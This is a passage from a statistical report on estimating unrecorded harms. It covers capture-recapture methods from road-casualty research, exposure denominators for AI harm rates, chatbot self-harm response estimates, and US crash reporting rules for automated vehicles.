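People hit by vehicles are more likely to be on both lists, which inflates the overlap and makes the combined estimate too low. Stratification corrects this by estimating each group separately and adding the results. It works only for differences that the records show, and it leaves some groups with very few matches, such as the 20 here.

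Unequal chances of being listed do not bias the estimate if they affect only one of the lists. If the hospitals had treated a third of each group, 200 people would have been on both lists and the combined estimate would have been 1,200, however unevenly the police had recorded the groups. A random sample therefore makes a very good second list.

### Adding a third list

With three lists, statisticians can allow for some dependence between them. They usually fit log-linear models, which predict how many cases appear in each combination of lists and can include terms for pairs that overlap more or less than they would by chance. They still have to assume that there is no further dependence involving all three lists.

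Tin Tin, Woodward and Ameratunga (2013), in *Completeness and accuracy of crash outcome data in a cohort of cyclists*, followed 2,590 New Zealand cyclists for a median of 4.6 years. They found 1,336 crashes in insurance claims, hospital records and police reports, and estimated that another 477 crashes appeared in none of these sources (95% interval 362 to 629).

That figure is an average over six models, which gave estimates from about 160 to 560. Two of them can be checked by hand. Among crashes with no hospital record, 1,170 were known only to the insurer, 9 only to the police and 19 to both. If the insurer and the police are independent for these crashes, 1,170 × 9 ÷ 19 = 554 are missing. Among crashes with no police record, the same 1,170 were known only to the insurer, 16 only to the hospitals and 104 to both. If the insurer and the hospitals are independent for these crashes instead,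 1,170 × 16 ÷ 104 = 180 are missing.

Tin Tin and colleagues gave the first of these models 86% of the weight because it fitted the data best. The other five gave estimates below the published interval, although three of them fitted badly. The result also depends heavily on the nine crashes known only to the police. With twelve such crashes instead of nine, the first model would have given an estimate of 739.

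A follow-up survey offered a rough check on the 74% completeness that the models implied. Of 187 cyclists who reported a crash in the past year that needed medical or police attention, 118 (63%) had one in the records. But the records also contained crashes for 82 cyclists who had reported none, so the survey was incomplete too.

### Road injuries in France

The largest application to road casualties uses the Lyon trauma registry, which covers the Rhône county. Researchers linked the registry to police records and used capture-recapture to estimate the total number of casualties in the county. They then calculated correction factors for police undercounting of different kinds of casualty and applied them to police figures for the whole country.

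*Actual incidences of road casualties, and their injury severity* (Amoros, Martin and colleagues, 2008) estimated that France had 400,200 non-fatal road injuries in 2004, while police recorded 108,727. Over 1996–2004, the estimated injury rate was 3.4 times the police rate for all injuries and 2.2 times for serious ones. *Estimated Road Traffic Injuries, France, 1996–2004*, on the French public health agency's website, gives a yearly average of 514,300 people injured, 60,800 of them seriously.

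The national figure depends on the assumption that police elsewhere in France miss the same kinds of casualty as often as police in the Rhône do. Zullo, Large and colleagues later avoided that assumption in *Estimated number of seriously injured road users admitted to hospital in France* (2021) by using national hospital records. Hospitals had noted the cause of an injury in only 28% of cases, so they estimated each patient's chance of having a recorded cause and weighted the patients accordingly, counting a road casualty with a one in four chance as four people.

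The researchers estimated about 100,000 hospital admissions a year for 2010–2017, while the police recorded between 26,000 and 30,000. Their totals for serious injuries were close to those from the Rhône method. This agreement is decent support for the estimates, though the same research group produced both sets and the local check was mixed. For seriously injured people living in the Rhône, the hospital method gave 323 in 2011, close to the registry's 328. In 2015 it gave 474 against the registry's 318, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

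### The case against the method

The most forceful critics are Jarvis, Lowe and colleagues. *Children are not goldfish* compared police and hospital records of children seriously injured on the roads of Northumbria, in north-east England, between 1990 and 1995. The police recorded 1,009 children and the hospitals 836. Matching on sex, age, date and home postcode gave 357 children on both lists, which implies a total of about 2,360.

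Dropping the requirement that postcodes match added 131 matches and lowered the estimate to 1,729. Other choices about matching and grouping raised it to as much as 2,743. The police had recorded another 125 of the hospital patients as having "slight" injuries. Adding them to both the police list and the overlap would lower the first estimate to about 1,970, so part of the apparent gap was misclassification.

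The lists were not independent either. Official advice was for police to ask the hospital whether a child had been admitted, and the families of injured passengers had an insurance reason to contact the police. Pedestrians were the most likely to be on both lists and cyclists the least. Jarvis and colleagues concluded that the method can show very little about the size or nature of the group missing from both lists. They recommended studying the unmatched cases closely to learn what keeps people off each list.

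They also describe a study of injured teenagers in Pittsburgh in which some two-list estimates were smaller than the number of injuries the researchers had already counted. They add that estimates of animal populations have nearly always turned out far too low. But missed matches and out-of-scope cases push estimates up, so capture-recapture does not give a safe minimum.

The Pakistani highway study described earlier shows why declining to estimate unrecorded casualties can be the right choice. Bhatti and colleagues had three lists but did not use capture-recapture, because people injured far from Karachi were less likely to reach the Karachi hospitals in the study. They instead reported the 1,214 different people they had found. Applying the capture-recapture formula to each pair of their lists gives about 2,700 casualties for police and ambulance, 3,800 for ambulance and hospital, and 6,800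 for police and hospital.

Results from Malawi are more encouraging. Police records there implied 7.5 road deaths a year per 100,000 people, and hospital records implied 5.1. According to *Under-Reporting of Road Traffic Mortality in Developing Countries*, capture-recapture gave a rate of 19 to 21, and the World Health Organization reached a similar figure with a quite different method.

I think the critics are right to distrust precise totals but too pessimistic about rough ones. Only very large errors could overturn the French finding that police records miss most injuries. But a change of 10% or 20% in a capture-recapture estimate could easily come from the matching rules.

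### Why two AI databases are a poor pair

Nobody seems to have published a capture-recapture estimate of the harms missing from AI incident collections. Researchers could easily try one with the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, but the result would be badly misleading.

Both depend mainly on news coverage, so a harm that never becomes news has no chance of appearing in either. Jarvis and colleagues describe a study of injured child pedestrians in Auckland that had a similar limit. It compared hospital admission books with hospital discharge codes, found 260 children and estimated that only six were missing. That estimate may well be right for children admitted to hospital, but it could not include children treated by a family doctor.

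Dependence between the two collections makes the problem worse. A famous case produces many articles, so a volunteer is more likely to submit one to the database and the monitor's software is more likely to pick one up. Suppose AI causes 10,000 harms in a year and 1,000 of them reach the news. One collection has 400 of these, the other has 600, and 320 are in both. The estimated total is 400 × 600 ÷ 320 = 750. Together the collections contain 680 different harms, so they would look 91% complete while holding less than 7% of all harms.

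A third collection would not solve this. AIAAIC, the other long-running public repository, also relies mainly on news and trade media, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). A log-linear model could account for some of the overlap among the three collections, but it could not estimate harms that all three were bound to miss.

Matching is difficult too. Allmendinger and colleagues merged all three collections into 9,001 incidents. They used shared article addresses, dates within 45 days and similar wording to find candidate matches, then compared these with a language model. The model was instructed to keep records separate in uncertain cases, because a wrong merge erases an incident. That is sensible for building a list, but it would inflate a capture-recapture estimate. Their published totals also do not show the number of incidents in both the OECD's monitor and one of the other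 collections, which the formula needs.

The closest application to AI so far counts actions rather than harms. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested whether the method could estimate how many actions by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools) were missing from incomplete logs. A separate program counted every action, so the true total was known. The three sources were two activity logs, which outages interrupted at the same time, and a record of what the agents had changed by the end. The 95% interval contained the true total in 269 of 277 valid runs when the estimate used all three sources, and in 10 when it used only the two logs.

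The two news-based collections resemble those two activity logs because both miss the same harms for the same reason. In simulations, Theodoro also made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the final record could not show. The interval then contained the true value only 19% of the time, though it was hardly any wider. An office using this method for AI harm would get no warning of such a failure and would have no true total to check against.

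### Better pairs of sources

A good pair consists of sources that learn about harm in different ways. The best second source is a random sample, for the reason given above. These pairs are suggestions, and nobody has tested them for AI harm:

| Harm | One source | A less dependent source | What could still link them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-cloning fraud | Reports to banks and police | A random survey of households | Ashamed victims may tell neither the police nor an interviewer |
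| Benefits wrongly stopped by software | Appeals | An audit of randomly chosen decisions | Auditors may look harder at cases with an appeal on file |
| Illness after a chatbot's advice | Chatbot companies' records of complaints and safety flags | Randomly chosen hospital patients whom staff ask about chatbots | Patients with more explicit conversations may be easier for both to identify |
| Deaths | Companies' incident reports | Coroners' files | News coverage may prompt both |

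The audit is probably the strongest method, because it does not require victims to know that software made the decision. The pair of sources on deaths is the weakest, because neither is a random sample.

Suppose banks and police receive 3,000 fraud reports a year, and a survey finds 90 fraud victims, 18 of whom appear in those reports. The reporting rate is then 20%, and the estimated total is 15,000. Because the survey found only 90 victims, the 95% interval is wide, from about 10,600 to 25,600. If shame keeps people from both reporting fraud and disclosing it in the survey, the true total is probably higher than the estimate.

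### When the lists are not good enough

The British survey estimate described earlier is simpler because it does not require matching individuals. It was about 3.4 times the police count, so multiplying that count by 3.4 gives an estimated total. This method works only for harms that people notice and remember.

A lower bound is easier to establish than an estimate of the total. If investigators have confirmed 40 deaths to which a chatbot contributed, the true number is at least 40. Mengesha and colleagues use public incident databases as a lower bound. I would count only confirmed cases, because the AI Incident Database includes allegations that nobody has investigated, and false entries can make the bound too high. Lower bounds are also poor evidence of trends, because they can rise simply when investigators confirm more old cases.

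When there are no usable data, an office can ask experts for a plausible range. It should publish the range, the experts' names and their reasoning, since experts may agree only because they have read the same news stories. Mengesha and colleagues recommend declining to estimate if the experts cannot agree or if the top of the range is more than 100 times the bottom. Under that rule, an office could publish a range of 2,000 to 50,000 harms but not one of 500 to 200,000.

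Declining to estimate a harm is useful if the office explains what is missing. The office can do this for some kinds of harm and still publish figures for others. A report might give an estimate for fraud, a lower bound for deaths and no figure for dependency on AI companions, without adding them into a total that would hide the differences in quality.

### Reusing a multiplier

A multiplier is the inverse of the reporting rate, so an office can apply one to another year or group only if the reporting rate and the definition of the harm are the same there. In France, the multiplier is 3.4 for all injuries and 2.2 for serious ones, so using the first to estimate serious injuries would overstate them by more than half.

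A single multiplier also becomes inaccurate when the mix of cases changes. The reporting rates for French cyclists given earlier, which Amoros and colleagues cite, imply a multiplier of about 3 for cyclists hit by motor vehicles and 50 for those who crash alone. Suppose the police record 90 cyclists hit by motor vehicles and 10 who crashed alone. The true total is about 765, so the combined multiplier is 7.6. If they record 80 and 20 the next year, the true total is about 1,235, but the old multiplier still gives about 765. Using a separate multiplier for each group avoids this error.

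Borrowing from another country is riskier, because police forces, hospitals and insurance rules differ. Broughton, Keigan and colleagues used a common method to measure under-reporting in eight European countries, but conducted a separate study in each.

AI multipliers are likely to go out of date faster than road ones. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), public interest in AI brings more reports into the AI Incident Database, while individual incidents attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper suggests that the second effect is much stronger, but the balance could differ between kinds of harm and change within a year.

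A fixed multiplier makes the total more realistic in the year of the survey, but it cannot correct the trend. If a well-publicised lawsuit raised the reporting rate from 10% to 15% while the amount of harm stayed the same, an office that still multiplied its count by 10 would announce a 50% rise in harm. To correct the trend, the office has to measure the reporting rate again.

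## Measuring exposure to turn counts into rates

Even a complete count of AI harms would not show whether AI systems were becoming more dangerous, because the number of people using them keeps changing. According to figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected, ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users in January 2025 and about 850 million in December. If each user's risk had stayed the same, nearly three times as many people would have come to harm in December as in January. To separate wider use from greater danger, a statistician needs a measure of exposure, meaning the amount of opportunity for harm:

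harm rate = harms ÷ exposure

### How road statistics do it

Exposure on roads is usually measured by distance. Deaths on Britain's roads fell by 4% in 2025, while motor traffic grew by 1.9%, according to the Department for Transport's *Road traffic estimates in Great Britain 2025*, so deaths per mile fell by nearly 6%. Rates can also change which group appears to be at greater risk. In 2024, 692 car occupants and 340 motorcyclists died, but the Department for Transport puts the death rates per billion miles at 2.7 for car occupants and 115.2 for motorcyclists.

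Rates per mile can also mislead, because the department counts the miles that vehicles travel, not the miles that people travel in them. In 2024, bus and coach occupants had 1,145 casualties per billion vehicle miles, and car occupants had 274. But if the average bus had ten people on board and the average car 1.5, the rates per billion person-miles would be about 115 and 183, and the bus would be safer.

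The Department for Transport publishes no casualty rate for e-scooters because it lacks robust data on trips or mileage. It added e-scooters to the National Travel Survey in 2021, but the survey recorded few e-scooter trips. Transport for London's *London e-scooter trial safety factsheet phase 1* gives an injury rate per journey for rental scooters in the London trial but not for private ones, presumably because rental companies log every hire and nobody counts private journeys.

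The harms and the exposure also have to cover the same activity. When the Department for Transport studied badly injured hospital patients, it warned that some had crashed in fields or car parks, and its traffic figures don't include miles driven there. Dividing the harms from every company's chatbots by the number of ChatGPT users would create the same mismatch.

### Choosing a unit for AI

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls the lack of exposure data the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. Automated vehicles are the main exception, since their miles are countable. For other systems, there are several possible units:

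| Unit of exposure | Who holds the data | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Chatbot companies, with surveys as a rough check | One user asks a question a month and another talks for four hours a day |
| Sessions or conversations | Chatbot companies | Most are harmless, and companies may disagree about when one ends |
| Conversations of a risky kind | Chatbot companies, through automated filters | The filter's mistakes, and any harm that starts in an ordinary conversation |
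| Automated decisions | Employers, lenders, public bodies and their software suppliers | How much was at stake, and whether a person could overrule the software |
| Hours of autonomous operation | Companies that supply or use AI agents | How much an agent does in an hour, and what it has permission to change |

The share of organisations that use a technology may be useless as a measure of exposure, because it can barely change while use grows. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants. That share can hardly rise, but the number of applicants the software rejects could double next year. Nobody knows that number, because employers do not have to disclose AI's part in screening and suppliers do not report how many people they screen. Similarly, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the share of American jurisdictions where police use facial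 recognition rose only from 25% to 27% between 2023 and 2024, while police searches with one commercial system doubled.

Santoro describes three possible denominators for healthcare: every output of an AI model, every decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, and every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. Suppose 10 patients come to harm in a hospital that has 5,000 such encounters, 20,000 such decisions and a million outputs. The harm rate is then 1 in 500 encounters, 1 in 2,000 decisions or 1 in 100,000 outputs. Decisions seem the most useful denominator, because they are the moments when AI can affect treatment, and hospitals could record them if their software marked them. But as Santoro points out, even a perfect rate would not show that AI caused the harm. To show that, researchers would need to compare these patients with similar patients whose doctors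 had no AI.

The choice of unit can also reverse a comparison, as in this invented example of two chatbots over one month:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions for self-harm to which it contributed | 100 | 40 |
| Users | 10 million | 1 million |
| Conversations | 50 million | 40 million |
| Conversations about self-harm | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| Admissions per million users | 10 | 40 |
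| Admissions per million conversations | 2 | 1 |
| Admissions per 100,000 conversations about self-harm | 50 | 80 |

B looks four times as dangerous as A per user but half as dangerous per conversation, because its users talk to it eight times as often. B's maker would no doubt prefer the rate per conversation, but harmless conversations easily dilute that rate. If A became popular for recipes and its conversations doubled, its rate would halve even though suicidal users got the same answers as before. The last row is the best guide to how well each chatbot responds to a person in danger.

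No unit works well for dependency, because heavy use is both the exposure and a symptom. If a companion app's teenage users went from two hours a day to four, and the number who became dependent rose by half, the rate of dependency per hour of use would fall by a quarter.

### A method for comparing two years

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for estimating whether an AI harm is becoming more or less common relative to exposure. It starts with a question template modelled on one that doctors use for clinical evidence: "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk events] per [timeframe]?" The subject and opportunity define the exposure, and the risk events define the harm. An analyst who wants to count wrongful arrests must therefore decide at the start whether to measure exposure in arrests, searches or police forces.

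The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using the best evidence available:

1. Direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as crash reports that the law requires.
2. A combination of partial sources, such as a survey and a company's published figures.
3. A plausible range from experts.
4. No estimate, if the experts cannot agree or their range is too wide.

The result is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates. The lower bound from incident databases, described earlier, makes little difference when the databases hold a tiny share of cases.

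Finally, the analyst compares the trends in exposure and in the harm rate, which gives four possible trajectories:

| | Harm rate falling | Harm rate rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating: keep monitoring, in case safeguards fail | Escalating: investigate urgently and consider regulation |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding: continue the present approach | Concentrating: protect the people still exposed |

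If the evidence does not establish both trends, the harm is "unclassifiable". The labels describe only direction, so "mitigating" can sound more reassuring than it should. If exposure triples and the harm rate halves, the harm counts as "mitigating" even though the total amount of harm rises by 50%.

The method also gives each label a probability. The analyst assigns every estimate an uncertainty factor. For example, a factor of 2 on an estimate of 4 million means a 95% range from 2 to 8 million. A computer repeatedly draws random values from these ranges and calculates the two trends. Changes smaller than about 5% count as flat, and a draw with a flat trend is unclassifiable. A final adjustment shifts more probability to "unclassifiable" when the draws disagree about a trend's direction.

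### Chatbots and self-harm

The main example is again conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, which Mengesha and colleagues looked for in the AI Incident Database. The exposure is all conversations in which American users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The OECD's monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after they removed duplicates and general stories, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. These were too few to show a trend, so they built their estimate from company data.

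OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 850 million weekly users, that would be nearly 1.3 million people a week.

For January 2024, the calculation runs roughly as follows. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users, of whom about 18% (25 million) were in the United States. ChatGPT had about three-quarters of the market, which implies 34 million American users of all chatbots. If 0.15% of them had one relevant conversation a week, there were about 50,000 such conversations. OpenAI's test results suggested that ChatGPT's default model responded badly in about 60% of difficult cases, which gives about 30,000 harmful responses a week. The researchers used 60% until July 2025, then 20% for August and September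 and 8% for the rest of the year, as OpenAI introduced newer models. Adding up the months gives:

| US estimates | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 as a multiple of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Harmful responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harmful responses per relevant conversation | 60% | 33% | about 0.55 |

Exposure rose and the harm rate fell, so the trajectory is "mitigating". With uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the published probabilities were 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating. Without the last, cautious adjustment, the rounded estimates give about 82% for mitigating, 4% for unclassifiable and 14% for escalating. Most of the doubt in the published result therefore comes from that adjustment. The uncertainty factors are also rough guesses.

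### How far to trust the result

The 4 million figure is a count of responses, not injuries. Many people who got a bad answer will have come to no harm, and others will have hurt themselves despite getting a good one. A response can also fall short of OpenAI's standards without encouraging suicide.

The estimate also applies the 0.15% figure well beyond the data behind it. OpenAI calculated the figure from ChatGPT's users in 2025, called it an initial analysis and warned that it might change materially. Mengesha and colleagues applied it to Americans only, to every week of both years and to every company's chatbots. They also assumed one relevant conversation per user per week. As ChatGPT's share of users fell from around 80% to 60%, more of the estimate covered users of other companies' chatbots, for which no comparable figure had been published. Google, whose Gemini is the second most used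 chatbot, had released no such figure by May 2026.

An error in the 0.15% would matter less for the trend than for the totals. If the true share were 0.3% in both years, the numbers of conversations and harmful responses would both double, but the harm rate would stay the same. The fall from 60% to 33% depends almost entirely on the test results, which are the weakest part of the calculation. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and it says the error rates do not represent ordinary use, so the real number of harmful responses could be far below 4 million.

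Other evidence from OpenAI suggests a change in the same direction, but a smaller one. Clinicians compared answers to difficult conversations about self-harm and found 52% fewer undesired responses from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. Reducing the 60% by that much would leave 29% at the end of 2025 instead of 8%, and the harm rate for the whole year would still be lower than in 2024. But all this evidence comes from the company that makes the product, and nobody outside it can repeat the measurements.

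Annual totals also hide the fall in late 2025. On the same assumptions, chatbots gave about 130,000 harmful responses in January 2024, more than 600,000 in July 2025 and about 130,000 in December 2025. An official who saw only the annual figures would think the total was still rising. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses a rise and fall within one period.

A single rate for all users could hide a rise in one group. Suppose teenagers had 1 million of the 12 million conversations in 2025. The totals in the table would still fit if the adult rate fell from 60% to 30% while the teenage rate rose from 60% to 70%. Santoro wants healthcare rates broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care for the same reason. Age matters most here, since many of the best-known deaths involved teenagers, but data by age are only starting to appear. Chakarian (2026) reports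 in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use in 2026.

### Why scams and cyberattacks could not be classified

The method works badly for deliberate harm, because criminals do not report how often they try. For investment scams that use deepfakes (realistic AI-made video, images or voices), Mengesha and colleagues started from complaints to the FBI. Complaints about investment fraud of all kinds rose by about half, from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI. Another 2025 figure, about 62,000, covers cryptocurrency scams, which the FBI associates with AI-generated media. The true number of complaints involving deepfakes could be close to either figure.

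Exposure was even harder to measure. The right unit is attempted scams, including those that people ignored. Security companies report steep increases in deepfake attacks, but they measure different things, such as fraud attempts against call centres. If attempts rose by a factor of 1.3, each attempt became more likely to succeed and the trajectory would be "escalating", but if attempts doubled, it would be "mitigating". The number of Americans online has been stable since 2023, so using it as the measure of exposure would have shown only that fraud was rising.

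The question about cyberattacks concerned large financial organisations that suffered data breaches after attacks using AI. The telecoms company Verizon, which publishes a yearly report on breaches, recorded 117 at financial organisations with at least 1,000 employees in one year and 50 in the next. Over the same period, the total for the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. In most cases, Verizon did not know the size of the organisation, so it is unclear whether breaches at large organisations rose or fell. No source counts breaches involving AI separately. Failed attacks mostly stay private, so exposure is unknown too.

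Wrongful arrests after false face matches also could not be classified, mainly because nobody could estimate how many there were. A rate requires both a count of harms and a measure of exposure, so better data on use would not have been enough to classify them.

### The usage data governments would have to require

Some companies already publish usage data, but in forms that suit research on adoption better than safety statistics. For example, OpenAI ranks countries by messages per person, and a ranking cannot be used as the denominator of a rate. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) covers only individual plans, which leaves out people who use ChatGPT through an employer's account. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* uses self-reported ages to show how the share of messages from older users has changed in each country.

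To calculate harm rates for chatbots, a government would need monthly numbers of users, conversations and hours of use from every large provider, split by country, age band and model version. It would also need the number of conversations in a few risky categories, such as self-harm and medicines. The statistical office should write the definitions, including when a conversation ends, because companies would otherwise choose their own.

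The risky categories need particular care because, as OpenAI notes, even an accurate test for something rare can flag more false cases than true ones. Suppose that 1,500 of a million users show signs of suicidal intent. A filter finds 1,350 of them and wrongly flags about 1,000 others, so the company reports 2,350. If an improved filter halves the false flags, the reported total drops to 1,850. Measured exposure falls by 21% and the harm rate appears to rise by 27%, although only the filter has changed. Companies should therefore have people check a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations, and should run the old and new filters side by side for a few months.

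For automated decisions, the duty should fall on the organisation using the software, because it knows how many people it assessed and what happened to them. Public bodies could start with their own benefits and policing systems. For AI agents, the number of tasks and the permissions they had would be a better measure of exposure than hours alone. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers work with model providers to track how much their customers use AI, so some of these records may be created for commercial reasons.

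For scams, the best source is probably a household survey that asks about attempts as well as losses. It would miss attempts that people did not notice, but it would count losses and attempts among the same people. Surveys could also cover models that people run on their own computers, which leave no log with any company. They are less useful for rare kinds of use, which, like rare harms, need very large samples.

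Companies will object that usage figures are commercially sensitive. A statistical office could collect them in confidence and publish only totals, but this offers limited protection when there are so few large providers. If two companies supply nearly all of a country's companion apps, each can subtract its own figure from the total and closely estimate the other's. The office would have to leave some of the most useful rates unpublished unless the law put the public's interest in knowing them above the companies' interest in confidentiality.

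## Crash reports on automated vehicles in the United States

Automated cars offer the best test so far of the methods described above. Since 2021, companies have had to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Police record many of the same crashes independently, and miles driven are a natural measure of exposure, although NHTSA still does not require companies to report them.

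### What companies have to report

The duty to report crashes comes from an order that NHTSA issued in June 2021 and has amended three times. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It applies only to companies that NHTSA names, currently 106 carmakers, suppliers, software developers and fleet operators, so private owners do not have to report.

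The order distinguishes two kinds of system. Driver assistance (Level 2 on the industry's scale) can steer and control speed together, but the driver must watch the road throughout. Automated driving (Levels 3 to 5) does all the driving, at least in some conditions. Tesla's Autopilot is driver assistance, and Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4. Companies have to report more crashes for automated driving:

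| Result of the crash | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| None of these, but a tow truck removes a vehicle | No report | Within 5 days |
| Only lesser damage, probably over $1,000 | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
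| Damage of $1,000 or less, and the automated vehicle crashed alone or hit something | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, and another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

The system must also have been on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and its end. This stops a company from leaving out a crash because the software handed control back two seconds before impact. But it brings in crashes that a driver caused after taking over, so the reports include any crash with automation in use during or shortly before it, whether or not the automation was to blame. In one report from September 2026, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, a robotaxi was waiting at a red light in Atlanta when a car ran into the back of it.

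A company must report a crash once it has "notice" of it, which can come from the vehicle, a customer, a lawsuit or a newspaper, even if it hasn't yet verified the account. The EU's Article 73, by contrast, lets a company wait until it sees at least a reasonable likelihood that its AI system was a cause. The American rule leaves less to the company's judgement, but the resulting reports include some allegations that turn out to be wrong.

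The burden on companies seems modest. NHTSA estimates in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that each report takes two hours and that the industry spends 19,208 hours a year on them. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* puts the labour cost at about $2.4 million, or roughly $22,000 per company. A company that reports late or incompletely risks a fine of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

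### What the public can see

NHTSA publishes the reports as data files and updates them monthly. To protect privacy, it withholds the day of the crash and the last six characters of the vehicle's identification number. Companies can also ask it to withhold three things as business secrets: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash.

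A reader would most want these details after a death. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (November 2026), Hill and Parkinson described three newly identified fatal crashes in which Tesla's driver assistance was reportedly on, and questioned how much anyone could learn from the redacted records. Hiding the software version also harms the statistics. If an update doubled the crash rate, outsiders would see more crashes but could not tie them to the update.

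NHTSA expects about 5,425 initial reports a year on automated driving and 3,704 on driver assistance. Both are planning estimates, though the agency says the driver assistance figure matches the number it has been receiving. The higher figure for automated driving does not show that it is more dangerous, because 2,615 of the 5,425 are monthly reports of minor crashes that a driver assistance company would not have to report. There are also far fewer robotaxis than cars with driver assistance, which number in the millions.

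### Faults in the counts

The most serious fault is that some companies learn of a larger share of their crashes than others. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that some cars transmit crash data almost immediately, while other manufacturers learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them and mentions that the system was on. Suppose two carmakers' driver assistance systems are each involved in 1,000 reportable crashes. If one company learns of 950 and the other of 200, the system of the company with better data looks almost five times as dangerous. NHTSA warns that this makes the reports statistically unrepresentative. The problem is much smaller for robotaxi operators because they watch their fleets closely.

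Duplicate reports are easier to deal with. Under earlier versions of the order, a carmaker, a software developer and a fleet operator might all report the same crash. Since June 2025, only one of them generally has to, unless another has materially different information. Companies also send updates, which appear as new versions of the same report. NHTSA adds a code that links reports of the same crash, but the code can be missing or wrong if a company mistyped the vehicle's identification number. Counting the rows in the file therefore gives too high a total for crashes.

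Some older reports also misclassify driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse. NHTSA is working with companies to correct them. If the type of system is still unknown, NHTSA leaves the crash out of its charts and puts it in a separate file.

### Late and missing reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla after noticing that the company had submitted many reports several months or more after the crashes. The order then in force generally required companies to report within one or five days of learning of a crash. According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla submitted many of the late reports in a single batch. Claims Journal (2025) reported that Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

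A month later, NHTSA sent Tesla a list of 123 potentially late reports in a letter, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). The agency also said it had received allegations that customers had told Tesla of crashes the company never reported, and it asked for a list of any such cases. NHTSA made no finding in the letter that Tesla broke the rules.

Late reports have a limited effect on a yearly total if statisticians count crashes by the month they happened and treat recent months as provisional. Missing reports are worse, because nothing in the data shows that they are missing. NHTSA says it looks for them by checking police reports, news stories and consumer complaints, but it has rejected proposals for independent verification of companies' submissions, partly because that would delay the reports.

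The audit also makes Tesla's recent crash trend hard to interpret. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, counted 950 crashes with air bags deployed in Teslas using driver assistance between January and September 2026. By its figures, that is about 2.7 times the number a year earlier, and crashes rose faster than miles. These counts don't show whether the software got worse, because city driving, which is harder, also grew from 36% to 42% of the miles in Tesla's own safety reports, and a company that has just repaired its data collection may learn of crashes it would previously have missed.

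### The break in June 2025

The third amendment also changed which crashes companies must report. They no longer report driver assistance crashes that qualified only because a vehicle was towed. For automated driving, they used to report every crash but can now leave out minor ones in which another vehicle hit theirs. A fall in the totals after June 2025 would therefore not be evidence that the cars had become safer.

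A statistician can avoid most of this break by counting only crashes in which someone died, someone went to hospital or an air bag deployed. Companies had to report these under both versions, and NHTSA has kept the older files. Crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists are less suitable, because the earlier wording covered any crash that "involved" a pedestrian or cyclist, while the current wording requires a vehicle to have hit one. Once duplicates are removed, the narrower series should be fairly consistent, though it would contain many fewer crashes.

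NHTSA refused requests to change the 30-second window partly because a different window could make trends harder to compare. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, and it could change the thresholds again when it does, which would break the series.

### Why NHTSA does not ask for mileage

Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles drive. In 2026, when people asked the agency to add mileage to its crash-reporting order, it replied that the order is an early warning of defects and "not currently a program designed to support normalized" comparisons between technologies. NHTSA can ask for mileage when it investigates a particular company.

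Collecting crash reports without a crash rate is defensible for finding defects, because a regulator can recognize unsafe driving from the crashes themselves. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes how the agency identified 16 crashes of vehicles using one company's software, some of which had changed lanes into the path of other cars. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2026, and by August Avride was recalling 223 vehicles to update the software.

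But Avride also said that its crashes had become steadily less frequent relative to its mileage. Readers of the federal data cannot check this, or any claim that one system is safer than another, without mileage figures. These would be easy to collect, since fleet operators already know how far their vehicles travel, and NHTSA could publish them beside the crashes without ranking the systems itself.

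### How studies compare robotaxis with people

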